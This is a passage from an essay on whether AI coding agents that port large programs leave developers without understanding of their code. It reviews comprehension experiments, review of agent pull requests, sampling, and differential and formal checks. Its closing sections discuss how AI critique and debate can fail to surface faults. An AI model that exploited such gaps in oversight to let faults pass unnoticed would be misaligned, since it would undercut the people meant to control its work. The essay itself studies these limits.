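Qiao and colleagues found a similar contrast in screen recordings. After writing code, the students who understood the program better went back to look at code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's answers, while the others spent 24%. Copilot's explanations focused on the code at hand, so a student could read many of them without learning how the rest of the program worked.

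In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78%, while those who let changes through by typing the next request scored 62%. Both groups scored below the average for chatbot users, who had written most of their code themselves. In the fault-finding task, participants were slower if they had kept more of the model's lines and pasted more of the task description into their prompts.

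People chose their own habits, so none of this shows that the habits caused the understanding. Students who reviewed file by file had scored higher on a web programming quiz before the experiment (71% against 60%). The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for those scores, but a short quiz can't measure everything that makes someone a careful programmer.

Alakmeh and colleagues divided their 21 students into three types. Eight "AI-steered" students averaged 0.36 for comprehension, ten who insisted on understanding a change before making it averaged 0.76, and three self-sufficient students averaged 0.73. These results need particular care because the researchers used the students' sketches and answers to assign the types, so students were classed as AI-steered partly because they scored low. Three of the eight AI-steered students also did not have ChatGPT for the first task.

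The ten students who insisted on understanding did understand the system as well as the self-sufficient students, but only three finished the first task and none finished the second. Most were not fluent in the particular tools. A developer may therefore be able to explain a program correctly but not repair it without help.

Surveys suggest that gaps in understanding also occur outside the laboratory, but can't measure those gaps. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. They found that 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards, though one such experience would be enough for a developer to agree.

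The researchers also watched 14 developers at work and found that how well they understood code depended on whether they had written it or knew the team's conventions, not on seniority. If knowing the conventions can substitute for having written the code, a document like Bun's porting guide may preserve more understanding than one would expect from these experiments.

A survey that Undo paid for deserves less weight, because the company stands to gain if managers worry that their engineers no longer understand their software. Undo sells tools that record a running program so that engineers can replay what happened. According to Deslandes (2026), in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried*, its business is expensive bugs in old code whose authors nobody can find. The survey also relied on self-reports and didn't test people's understanding.

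### When people already know the program

In all five experiments, people had to learn something new to them. Developers who migrate a program may have worked on it for years, and handing the migration to an agent doesn't erase what they know. Suppose the participants in the fault hunt had written a method in Java by hand and an agent had then translated it into Rust. They would still remember how the method was supposed to work, and could probably find a reversed condition in the Rust almost as fast as in the Java.

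They might do worse on faults the translation introduced, like the one in Bun's assertion. Catching that one required knowing Rust, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that people learn less about a new tool when an AI uses it for them.

When agents do a migration, developers are therefore more likely to miss learning the new library or language than to lose their understanding of the old program. They may learn it later if they work with the new code by hand, but the gap could last if agents make the later changes too.

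A team that inherited its program has little earlier knowledge of it to rely on. Its members are like the students in Qiao and colleagues' study, except that the agent changes the whole program rather than 2% of it.

The experiments were also much shorter than a real migration. They tested people within minutes of finishing, mostly after less than an hour of programming, whereas a port by hand takes weeks or months. If people remember more of something they have worked on for that long, the experiments understate what developers would gain from a manual port. On the other hand, most of the participants were students or junior engineers working alone, while professionals have colleagues to ask and know that they may have to maintain the result.

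The tools have also changed since these studies. The agent in Balepur and colleagues' study ran on GPT-4.1, and Alakmeh and colleagues used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Current agents make fewer elementary mistakes, so the people directing them have fewer occasions to look closely at the code. The agents are also much better at answering questions about the code. The older experiments can't show which of these changes affects understanding more.

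### An experiment on migration

A direct test would need a program that some developers know and others don't, such as a booking system of about 5,000 lines with a test suite. The developers would have to port it faithfully to another language. Sumner's estimate for porting Bun by hand works out to roughly 800 lines per person per working day. At that rate, one person could port the booking system in six or seven working days.

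1. Half the developers spend a week fixing bugs in the old program, while the other half don't see it. Everyone then takes a first test of what they know about it.
2. Within each half, chance decides who ports the program by hand and who directs an agent and reviews its work. A third group spends the same number of days fixing bugs in the old version and then receives a finished port.
3. The researchers tell everyone that they will have to maintain the new version, because developers in a real company would know this.
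4. Everyone takes a second test straight after the port and a third a month later, without AI but with the code in front of them.

The questions should cover all four kinds of understanding, including the reasons behind the code, but should not test whether people recognise their own lines. It is also worth asking developers how well they think they understand the program, because an overconfident reviewer is more dangerous than one who knows what to look up. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) measures both perceived and actual understanding in a study that uses Claude Code.

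*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) grades people's understanding of the process separately from their understanding of the solution. Someone who directed an agent for two days might be able to describe how the port proceeded but not what the new code does when a payment fails.

After the questions, developers would repair faults, in a task modeled on the one in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026). Participants in that study built a course enrollment system, some of them with AI. The researchers then switched the AI off and removed the instructions that made the program wait for its database. Participants had 30 minutes to find out why courses were appearing that shouldn't have been there and repair the program by hand.

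The booking system would need at least two such faults. One should be in logic that the port carried over, such as a retry that can buy a second seat, and the other should come from a difference between the languages, like Bun's assertion. If developers who knew the old program repaired the first fault equally well whether they had ported by hand or with an agent, Sumner would be right that a faithful port preserves their understanding. If those who had used the agent did worse on the second fault, they would have missed learning the new language but kept their understanding of the program.

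The results for developers who had never seen the program would show how much people can learn from a migration. If those who ported it by hand did much better than those who directed an agent, delegation would have kept the latter from learning as much. The argument's first premise depends on a comparison with bug fixing, which the third group provides.

The agent users would also finish early, and how they spent the remaining days could determine the result. The simplest solution is to let them do other work on the program, as a real team would. Another group could spend the time studying the new code. If that group came to understand the code as well as the people who had ported it by hand, then understanding would depend on time spent with the code rather than on who wrote it.

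The gap Shen and Tamkin found was about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, a study needs about 29 people in each group, or about 115 if the gap is half as large. Even with 29 per group, and only two groups of developers who already knew the program, one porting it by hand and the other with an agent, the study would need nearly 60 professionals for two or three weeks each. That is about as much work as Sumner expected a manual port of Bun to take.

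## Whether review keeps people's understanding up

Developers who hand a migration to an agent usually still review the result, and reading the code might teach them much of what they would have learned by writing it. The argument's third premise assumes it doesn't. Testing this half of the premise requires knowing how much people learn from review and whether anyone reads the code, since a large port contains far more code than a team can read.

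### Finding faults and spreading knowledge

Code review has two main purposes. Reviewers look for faults before a change reaches users, and they learn how the program is changing, so that the person who wrote the change isn't the only one who knows about it. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied both purposes at Microsoft. The researchers watched 17 employees review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

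Finding faults was the most popular reason for doing reviews, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Only 8% ranked passing on knowledge first, though 38% put it in their top three. But only 14% of the review comments were about faults, mostly small logic errors. The largest group, 29%, suggested improvements such as clearer wording or removing unused code.

*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites this study as evidence that review was never mostly about bugs. That may be right, but the comments aren't good evidence of learning. Only 12 of the 570 comments passed on knowledge in the study's sense, by pointing the author to something useful to read. A reviewer who learns a lot from reading a change may also have no reason to comment on it.

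The reviewers' difficulties are more relevant to migration. Their main problem was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In the survey, 91% of programmers took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper. Finding faults required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Review therefore depends on some of the understanding it is meant to spread. A team that knows its program well can probably learn more from reviewing an agent's port than a team that has just inherited the program.

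At Microsoft, reviewers could also ask the author, and they often did. An agent can answer questions too, but Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that tools usually discard its reasoning once the change is ready, so the reviewer may be the first person to work out why the code is the way it is.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Much of the recent research uses AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 such pull requests received no review, and that most of the rest were reviewed only by AI tools. By their counts, a person reviewed about 16% of the total.

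The gap in review rates between agents and people nearly disappears in projects that had pull requests from both, where a person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on people's. A reviewer can read the code carefully before giving such an instruction, but doesn't have to work out the repair. The remaining comments included many one-word approvals, so they don't show careful reading either.

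Reviewers may also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used data from the first seven months of 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. They approved 27.9% of these in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments on particular lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

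Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their work was sensible. A follow-up that also used AIDev, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but didn't find the decline it had predicted in the effort reviewers put into their comments. The explanation matters less for understanding than for safety, because a reviewer who approves good code after a quick look learns little about it, even if the approval was justified.

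Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The share of agents' merged pull requests that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as the share for people's pull requests. Yu and colleagues could still be right about habit, because a project can have a person look at nearly every change while its experienced reviewers look less closely.

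Who reviews the change also matters. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. That developer knows what the change was for and may be a good judge of it, but nobody else on the team learns anything from the review. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' pull requests receive more or less independent review than people's depends on whether this developer counts as independent.

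Studies also disagree about whether agents' pull requests attract more discussion than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that they attracted less and merged several times faster, while *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI.

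None of these figures measure reading time. Reviewers' median response time in Yu and colleagues' study rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting. According to Osmani, Faros AI found that the median review lasted 441.5% longer in teams that had moved from low to high AI use, but this could mean closer reading or a longer queue. Osmani also notes that Faros sells to software teams. Company records at the fintech startup studied in *Who Approved This?* (2026) couldn't show whether engineers read every changed line of agents' pull requests, so two engineers were asked privately.

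Merge rates are an even weaker measure of what reviewers understood. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that popular Python projects merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 38% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The gap is unlikely to mean that people understood Codex's code more than twice as well as Devin's.

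These studies measured what reviewers did but didn't test what they knew afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues also used 3,100 articles and online discussions to study what programmers believe about review's effect on understanding. Many writers thought shallow reviews leave a team with a poorer mental model of its software. Some thought this could happen even with attentive reviewers, if they check a change's purpose and overall design but leave the details to automated tools. Agarwal and colleagues present these beliefs as a theory for others to test.

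### 2,500 hours of reading

Reading every line would take a very long time. The usual figures for how fast people can review code come from a study at Cisco, in which 50 developers reviewed all changes to a conferencing product for ten months. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer faults per thousand lines when they reviewed more than 400 to 500 lines an hour or more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The article also recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because concentration drops.

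The study dates from 2006, and the company that ran it sold the review software. It also wasn't an experiment, so some reviews may have been fast and found few faults because the code was simple. The rate is still a reasonable starting point for code that someone needs to check carefully.

A port the size of Bun's adds about a million lines. One person would need 2,500 hours to read it at 400 lines an hour, or 2,000 hours at 500. At the slower rate, a reviewer who could manage four separate hours of close reading a day would need 625 working days, or about two and a half years without holidays.

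Sumner estimates that three engineers could have ported Bun by hand in a year, which is roughly as much work as reading all the code at this rate. A team that insisted on reading everything would therefore lose most of the time it saved by using agents, and would probably understand the code less well than if it had written it.

More reviewers could read the port faster. A team would need 57 people to read it in the eleven days it took to produce, and each would read less than 2% of it. They might find many of the faults, but none of them would know the whole program.

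Ordinary development has the same problem on a smaller scale. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a seemingly simple feature that came to 50,000 lines, which would take 125 hours to read. At Microsoft, the engineers on Copilot Cowork who each merged about 135 pull requests in a day had about three and a half minutes per request, assuming they worked eight hours and did nothing else.

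People don't read large changes from start to finish. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* summarises research by Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) in which reviewers mostly read that way only when a change was under 175 lines. With larger changes, they chose what to read by difficulty, for instance by reviewing the easy parts first.

### Checking the rule and a sample

Some migrations need much less reading than their size suggests. Suppose the travel company has a thousand calls that set a timeout in seconds, and it asks an agent to convert them all to milliseconds. A reviewer can decide once whether multiplying by a thousand is right, then have a script list every changed line that doesn't follow the rule and every call the agent left alone. Reading the other changed lines would teach the reviewer almost nothing.

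A port is less uniform, but many of its changes follow a few conventions. A reviewer could study the conventions and then read a random sample of files to see whether the agents had applied them properly. If *k* of *N* files contain a fault and the reviewer reads *n* of them, the probability that the sample contains none of the faulty files is:

```
P(no faulty file in the sample) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)
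```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If only a few files are faulty, the result is close to (1 − n/N)^k, because each faulty file has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. For a port of 1,448 files, like Bun's, the probability of missing every faulty file is:

| Faulty files | 50 files read | 100 files read | 300 files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 93.1% | 79.3% |
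| 5 | 83.9% | 69.9% | 31.3% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 23.7% | 0.9% |
| 145 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Sampling works very well for catching a mistake in a convention. If the agents misunderstood a rule and damaged a tenth of the files, a reviewer who reads 50 of them will almost certainly find the mistake. But if only one file is faulty, the reviewer would have to read 1,376 of the 1,448 to have a 95% chance of including it. Even if a reviewer read a hundred files and none had a fault, about 40 of the rest could plausibly be faulty.

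Bun's port had 19 known regressions. If each was in a different file, a random hundred files would have contained 1.3 of them on average. The reviewer would also have to recognise the fault, and the table's figures are for a reviewer who always does. In the fault hunt by Oertel and colleagues, people found only 67% of the planted faults in code they hadn't seen before. At that rate, if 20 files in the whole port are faulty, the chance of finding none of them by reviewing a random hundred rises from 24% to about 39%.

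Reading the sample also takes time. If the million lines were spread evenly, a hundred files would contain about 69,000 of them and take over 170 hours to read. Two people who each read four hours a day would need about a month, which is still much less than two and a half years.

A reviewer can do better by looking where exceptions are likely. In Bun's port, for instance, a reviewer could read every place where an agent left a note about rearranged code, and sample the rest. This wouldn't have caught the faulty assertion, because the agent translated it word for word and saw nothing unusual to note. But a person who knew that Rust drops such assertions from release builds could have searched the whole program in minutes for ones with side effects, though it might take years to learn enough to think of that search.

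The timeout migration has a similar weakness, because the script won't list a correctly converted setting that a second library still reads in seconds.

A sample is more useful for understanding than these odds suggest. A few dozen typical files could show developers who knew the old program how its patterns look in the new language. The third premise is therefore weakest for a uniform migration of a program the team already knows. A sample is much less useful to a team that never knew the program, because it shows neither the unusual parts nor the reasons behind them.

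### Osmani's case for unread code

Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line an AI wrote, but he withdrew that advice in September 2026. He now argues that people don't need to read all the code, but that every change needs some kind of review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it. That person decides whether automated checks are enough or someone should read the change closely.

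Part of his case is that there is now too much code for anyone to read carefully. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. He also doubts that reading was ever as reliable as people assumed, since human reviewers had missed the bugs behind many past incidents. Willison quotes a piece Osmani wrote with two colleagues on the Claude Code team. They argue that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check is most likely to catch it.

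According to Osmani, how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. On the travel site, both are easy for the colour of a button but hard for the code that retries a booking, because a fault there may appear only when an airline is slow, and by then customers have paid for second seats. Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, acknowledges that he isn't neutral.

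Ball, another programmer who builds coding agents, mostly relies on testing. He writes in *Do you have to know every line of code your agent writes?* that he usually knows beforehand what he wants the code to do and how he will test it. Osmani also describes a solo developer, Kun Chen, who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans for his agents, so he understands the purpose of each change before the code exists. Osmani notes that this suits someone with no large team and no decade-old system to maintain.

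The Node.js maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland lets AI implement security fixes and new features, but he still reviews every line that ships and thinks his output should depend on how well he can review. He checks whether a fix really prevents an attack and whether it is the right fix, which passing tests may not show. This is a good standard for security fixes to software that millions of people use. But he had used it for dozens of fixes over a few months, and it wouldn't work for a million lines of code.

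Another objection is that review is often the only guarantee that anyone besides the author reads the code, as Looney observes in *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die*. If an agent wrote the code and nobody reviews it, no person has read it. Osmani partly agrees. He thinks the right amount of review depends on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. He also warns against "borrowed confidence", where people trust a change because several AI models approved it, even though nobody has understood it.

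The most serious difficulty is that the owner has to know which parts of the program are risky to change. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) suggests dividing an old program into zones. Agents can work freely in the green zone, which has good tests. In the yellow zone, they first need tests that record what the code currently does. In the red zone, which includes payments and permissions, work goes ahead only if a person works with the agent on every step.

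Such a map is only as accurate as its author's knowledge of the code. A settings file that contains the number 30 looks green, but someone who knows that the booking code reads the same number, and that a retry can buy a second seat, would colour it red. A team that has forgotten this will confidently let an agent edit the file.

Osmani is right that a team can be responsible for code it hasn't read, as it already is for its libraries. But signing off a change doesn't make someone its owner in any useful sense. A fair minimum would be that the owner can explain what the change might break, how the team would notice and how to undo it. This takes less time than reading every line, but it requires a mental model of the program.

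### What practitioners propose

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources and gathered the widest collection of ideas for keeping such a model. Their review lists the practices people recommend but doesn't measure whether any of them work. The researchers call for testing the practices in real workplaces.

One popular idea is to keep changes small. A writer in the review never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. The Cisco study offers some support, because reviewers found more faults per thousand lines in small reviews. But that result is about faults, not understanding, and Conley, who examined the study, notes that reviewers seemed to find faults at a fixed rate per hour. Small changes also don't reduce the total amount of reading. At 400 lines each, a million-line port would become 2,500 pull requests. Splitting a port also takes planning, since the old and new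 parts have to work together until the port is finished. GitHub's team managed this by replacing one component at a time.

Several sources recommend that developers explain each change before merging it, including how it could fail and why the team chose that approach. One describes an agent that quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Some related evidence comes from Cisco, where developers added explanatory notes for reviewers in about 15% of reviews. Reviewers found hardly any faults in these changes, possibly because the developers had noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes.

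The notes could also have made the reviewers less critical. The researchers examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that this hadn't happened, because reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other parts of the code. Conley objects that the study doesn't show how often reviewers found faults in the lines with notes. In any case, the developers who wrote the notes had also written the code. The rule is meant to make developers study code they didn't write before explaining it, but they could instead ask the agent for an explanation and paste it in.

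The time required depends on how many changes need an explanation. At ten minutes each, explaining 135 pull requests a day would take more than 22 hours. A team could require explanations only for changes that affect payments or bookings, and explain a repetitive migration once rather than file by file.

Writing down the reasons for decisions takes less work. If somebody still remembers that a slow airline was the reason for a timeout, adding a comment beside it takes a minute. The best time to do this is before a port, while the people who know the old program can still read it easily. Alves went much further and catalogued the shopping-mall system's rules, which also gave him something to check the agent's version against.

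Agents can do some of this writing. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared thousands of merged pull requests and found that agents' descriptions matched their code at least as well as people's did. But the test measured how closely descriptions resembled the changed lines. An agent could score well by writing that the timeout is now 30,000 milliseconds, without knowing why it was originally set to thirty seconds.

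Osmani advises teams to write down only what the code can't show, such as outside constraints and the history behind odd decisions. For riskier parts of an old program, he has an agent write a short memo before any work begins. The memo lists the relevant code, its owners, its tests and any open questions, with a source for each claim. Somebody has to keep such documents up to date, and they add to a team's understanding only if people read them.

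Rotating reviewers should spread knowledge more directly. Yu and colleagues recommend it so that nobody reviews so many agents' changes that approval becomes a habit. The drawback is that people review unfamiliar files more slowly and usually notice less, as Bacchelli and Bird found. A team could pair a newcomer with someone who knows the code, though this would take two people's time.

Developers can also put off reading ported code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, counts pair programming before a pull request and refinement after it as forms of review. Developers could study each file when they next have to change it, and never spend time on files that nobody touches. This is efficient for most of a program, but a bad plan for code that someone may have to repair during an outage.

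### Working by hand and testing the team

Some of the writers Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed recommend regularly programming without AI, or keeping people in charge of certain work, such as payments and database migrations. The experiments on small programs make it plausible that these practices help.

Doing part of a migration by hand needn't take long. At the rate Sumner estimated for Bun, one engineer could port 1% of the program in about seven working days. The engineer would learn that part well, and learn how the two languages differ. It makes sense to choose a part with awkward exceptions, and to port it early enough to improve the agents' instructions. But the rest of the team would learn little unless they work on it together or discuss it afterwards.

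A team can also test what it knows. One source suggests a quarterly check in which the team picks files that change often, identifies which ones AI wrote, and sees whether two engineers can explain each of those. For 20 files, at half an hour per engineer per file, this takes 20 hours of engineers' time. Another source suggests counting how many of a program's rules exist for reasons nobody knows. Some sources instead favor tracking how long the team takes to recover from failures, but failures have already affected users by then, and recovery may be slow for other reasons.

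These tests can reveal gaps in developers' understanding but don't fill them. If managers use the scores to judge individuals, developers have a reason to hide what they don't understand. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore recommend keeping scores only for the whole team. Practical exercises may reveal more than explanations. The travel site's developers could switch off an airline in a test copy of the site, without warning, and see whether two of them can find and change the retry setting within ten minutes.

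## Whether oversight needs people who understand the code

Sampling files, explaining changes and running drills all take time from other work. They are worth that time only if the people who oversee a program need to understand it, which is the argument's fourth premise. If machines catch an agent's mistakes as reliably as people who know the code, a team could lose its mental model of a program and still control it.

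### Four oversight tasks

Somebody has to decide what the software should do, accept or reject each change, find the cause when something fails, and stop the agent or undo its work. Each of these tasks requires different knowledge.

Deciding what the software should do mostly takes knowledge of the business. The travel company's managers can decide, without reading any code, that no customer should ever pay for two seats. But a migration also raises questions that would occur only to someone who knew the code, such as whether airlines should still get thirty seconds. An agent could list every number like this and ask about it, but it can't supply a reason that nobody wrote down. Current models are also relatively weak at judgment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that when Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models some of its staff's work, the models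 did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a change must judge what it could break and whether the checks would detect the damage. To do this, the reviewer needs to know the rules that hold across the program, such as which parts share a timeout setting. The reviewer doesn't always need to read the code, because an automated check is enough for any rule it covers completely.

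Finding the cause of a failure takes the most knowledge of how the code works. On the travel site, the cause of a missing fare or a second charge on a customer's card might be several files away, in code that looks fine by itself.

Stopping an agent takes hardly any knowledge of the code. A person needs only permission, a working switch and a rule for when to use it. Undoing the agent's work is harder. Version control, which stores past versions of the code, can restore yesterday's program in minutes, but it can't return the seats the site bought overnight. If the new version saved bookings in a new format, the old one may be unable to read them. Undoing a port also gets harder every week. Bun's team could easily have gone back to Zig the day after the merge, but by the public release it would have had to abandon or redo thousands of later commits.

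Premise 4 is therefore least plausible when the task is stopping an agent and most plausible when it is diagnosing a failure. The main dispute is about accepting changes, because machine checks could replace much of the reading people do to review them.

### Tests, comparisons, fuzzing and proofs

Automated checks suit migration unusually well because developers can run the old program to see how the new one should behave, whereas they have to work out the correct behaviour themselves when they add a feature.

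A test suite records some of that behaviour in advance. Bun's million-odd assertions worked for both the Zig and the Rust version, but they didn't cover every case. One regression that Sumner describes involved UTF-16, which stores text in units of two bytes. When the text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the leftover byte at the end, while the Rust version crashed. More tests with an even number of bytes would have raised the number of assertions without catching this, because both versions would pass them.

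Developers can also feed the same inputs to the old and new versions and compare the results. Nobody has to predict the right answer. The travel site could record a month of fare searches and replay a random sample through both versions. Suppose the new version answers a share *p* of searches differently. The probability that *n* searches show no difference is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p*:

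```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

After a million matching searches, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than about three in a million differ. But this holds only for searches like the recorded ones. If every airline answered promptly that month, the comparison provides no evidence about timeouts.

Some comparisons also need a lot of preparation. Fares change from minute to minute, so the team has to replay the airlines' responses as well as the customers' searches. Replaying bookings against real airlines would buy the seats again, so the team needs to simulate the airlines. The simulation can't respond instantly, because that would hide the timeout fault. Someone also has to decide which differences don't matter. A filter that ignores the order of fares would hide a fault that puts the most expensive fare first.

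Fuzzing generates inputs that nobody recorded. A coverage-guided fuzzer repeatedly changes its inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. By July 2026, Bun's fuzzer had run Bun's parsers, which turn text into structured data, 100 billion times. Fuzzing works best for obvious faults, such as crashes. It usually can't detect a wrong answer that looks normal unless it can compare that answer with the old program's.

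Heavy use of these methods doesn't guarantee sound software. Before the port, Sumner's team fuzzed Bun's functions around the clock and ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit. The last Zig release still included fixes for crashes, such as one that occurred when a user's program reset a compressed stream while Bun was writing to it. The fuzzer may have found some of these faults, but it hadn't found them all.

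A proof of equivalence covers every input instead of a sample. For the travel site's timeout, the statement to prove is that for every whole number of seconds *t*, the new library behaves as the old one did if the program multiplies *t* by a thousand:

```
old_fetch(url, t) = new_fetch(url, 1000 × t)
```

A program called a solver can search for a value of *t* that makes the statement false, or show that none exists. Suppose the new library stores milliseconds as a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The solver would then find that the statement fails for any timeout above 2,147,483 seconds, about 25 days. No fare request needs that long, but a programmer may have used an enormous number to mean "never give up". Random testing with ordinary timeouts would never find this failure.

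No general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent, so a large program has to be proved equivalent piece by piece. The proof also depends on assumptions about the languages, the computer and outside systems such as the airlines. Within those limits, a proof is the best argument against premise 4. An agent can write it and a small, trusted program can check it, so people need to understand only the statement being proved, which specifies what the software is guaranteed to do, and not how the code works.

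### When the old program gives the wrong answer

All of these checks use the old program, or its tests, as the standard, which is a problem when the new program should behave differently. One Bun test gave the parser for TOML, a format for settings files, a document nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory for each level and read the document successfully.

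According to the test's name, the parser should give an error "instead of crashing". The purpose was evidently to prevent a crash, and the new version did that too. Someone who knows this can change the test, but a person who knows only that the old version gave an error might ask an agent to restore the error, making the program worse to match the specification.

A faithful port can also copy the old program's bugs. The Rust version of Bun inherited one that used a position just past the end of a list. A separate mistake in the port made the blocks for file names smaller, which made the inherited bug reachable, and the program stopped. Comparing the two versions wouldn't normally reveal a bug that both contain.

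Removing an old bug can also do harm. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* discusses Hyrum's Law, which holds that once an interface has enough users, some of them will depend on everything it observably does, regardless of what is documented. The paper's examples include a program's speed and the order of items in a file. After the port, Bun's team restored a behaviour that looks like a bug, ignoring the last byte of a text, to avoid a crash.

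*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* also argues that old code has survived real users and real loads, and that a rewrite discards this evidence. This is a serious objection to frequent rewrites, but teams can reduce the risk by letting a small group use the new version first, as Bun's team did with Claude Code's users. A check can then show where the versions differ, but people still have to decide which differences to keep. To do that, they need to know who uses the program and why it behaves as it does, and teams have often lost that knowledge.

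### How far agents resemble compilers

Programmers already trust plenty of code they almost never read, such as the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Haldar thinks agents are becoming reliable enough for their code to be treated the same way. For some kinds of application, he thinks a team can already keep the specification and regenerate the code, but he says agents aren't reliable enough yet in most cases.

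Compilers are also more consistent than AI agents. A compiler follows fixed rules, so the same version with the same settings translates the same construct in the same way, except where its optimisation rules call for something different. If a rule is wrong, the compiler's developers can correct it once for everybody. An agent may convert a timeout properly in one file and leave it unchanged in the next. Compilers have faults too, but huge numbers of programs pass through them, and researchers have spent decades generating strange programs to break them. A port happens only once, so its faults have less chance of being found this way.

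Code also has a far more exact meaning than a request in English. An agent porting a program starts from code, so its task is closer to compilation than building a feature is. Bun's agents had the whole Zig program as a specification, but most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages. A compiler's developers would have had to define a rule for each such construct before translating anything.

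Porting a program with agents differs from compiling it most clearly in what happens after the translation. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because they understand the source, which they keep and edit when the program needs to change. After agents port a program, the team usually abandons the old source and works on the output, which is now the program's source.

For a uniform migration, a team can get something closer to a compiler by asking the agent for a conversion program instead of a thousand edits. A script that finds calls to the fare library and multiplies their timeouts might take fifty lines. A developer can read it, test it on difficult cases, and correct and rerun it if it's wrong. This wouldn't work for a port where agents must trace each piece of data through the program to decide how the new language should handle it.

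Even compilers haven't removed the need for specialists. In a talk published by InfoQ, a speaker says that some people may still write assembly, the human-readable form of machine instructions, but most don't. The speaker concludes that an industry has to keep training people who can monitor its automation. Most programmers can ignore how compilers work because a few specialists understand them, but no one outside a company specializes in its booking program.

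### AI reviewers, critique and debate

An AI reviewer can notice things that tests don't cover, because it examines the code as well as the results. Bun's reviewers caught errors that the compiler had accepted. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* objects that even if one agent reviews another, somebody still has to specify exactly what the system should do. The objection is weaker for a port, where the old code specifies most of that behavior, but it applies in full to deliberate changes.

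Research on scalable oversight has a more careful version of this idea, called critique, in which one model looks for faults in another's work and a person judges each criticism. Checking a criticism usually takes less knowledge than finding the fault. If a critic model had pointed out that release builds would drop a call inside Bun's assertion, a programmer could have confirmed this in Rust's documentation without knowing what the call was for.

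Critique has two drawbacks. When a critic finds nothing, a person has little to check and can trust that result only as far as the critic's past accuracy justifies. False alarms also take time to check. If two reviewers each raised one false alarm in every file of a port like Bun's, and a person spent five minutes on each, the 2,896 alarms would take about 240 hours.

Bun's team avoided this expense by leaving most of the judging to other agents. The port therefore shows that AI critique can find faults in a very large codebase, but it gives less evidence about whether critique helps people oversee code they don't understand.

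In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a debater can expose a false claim by leading the judge to one small point they can check. Suppose one model claims that no part of the travel site retries a booking automatically. The judge would have to search the whole program to confirm this, but if the claim is false, the other model can refute it by pointing to a line that retries a booking.

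The judge still has to understand that line and know that retrying a booking can buy a second seat. Debate also works only if at least one debater knows about the fault. If neither does, the judge hears them argue confidently about something else.

PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers to failures, predicts that AI review will be "better on average and worse in the tail", meaning that it will catch more ordinary faults but miss more of the rare ones that cause outages. This is a vendor's guess, but if it is right, a team could see its average results improve for months while its risk of a serious failure grew.

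### When the author and the reviewer share a model

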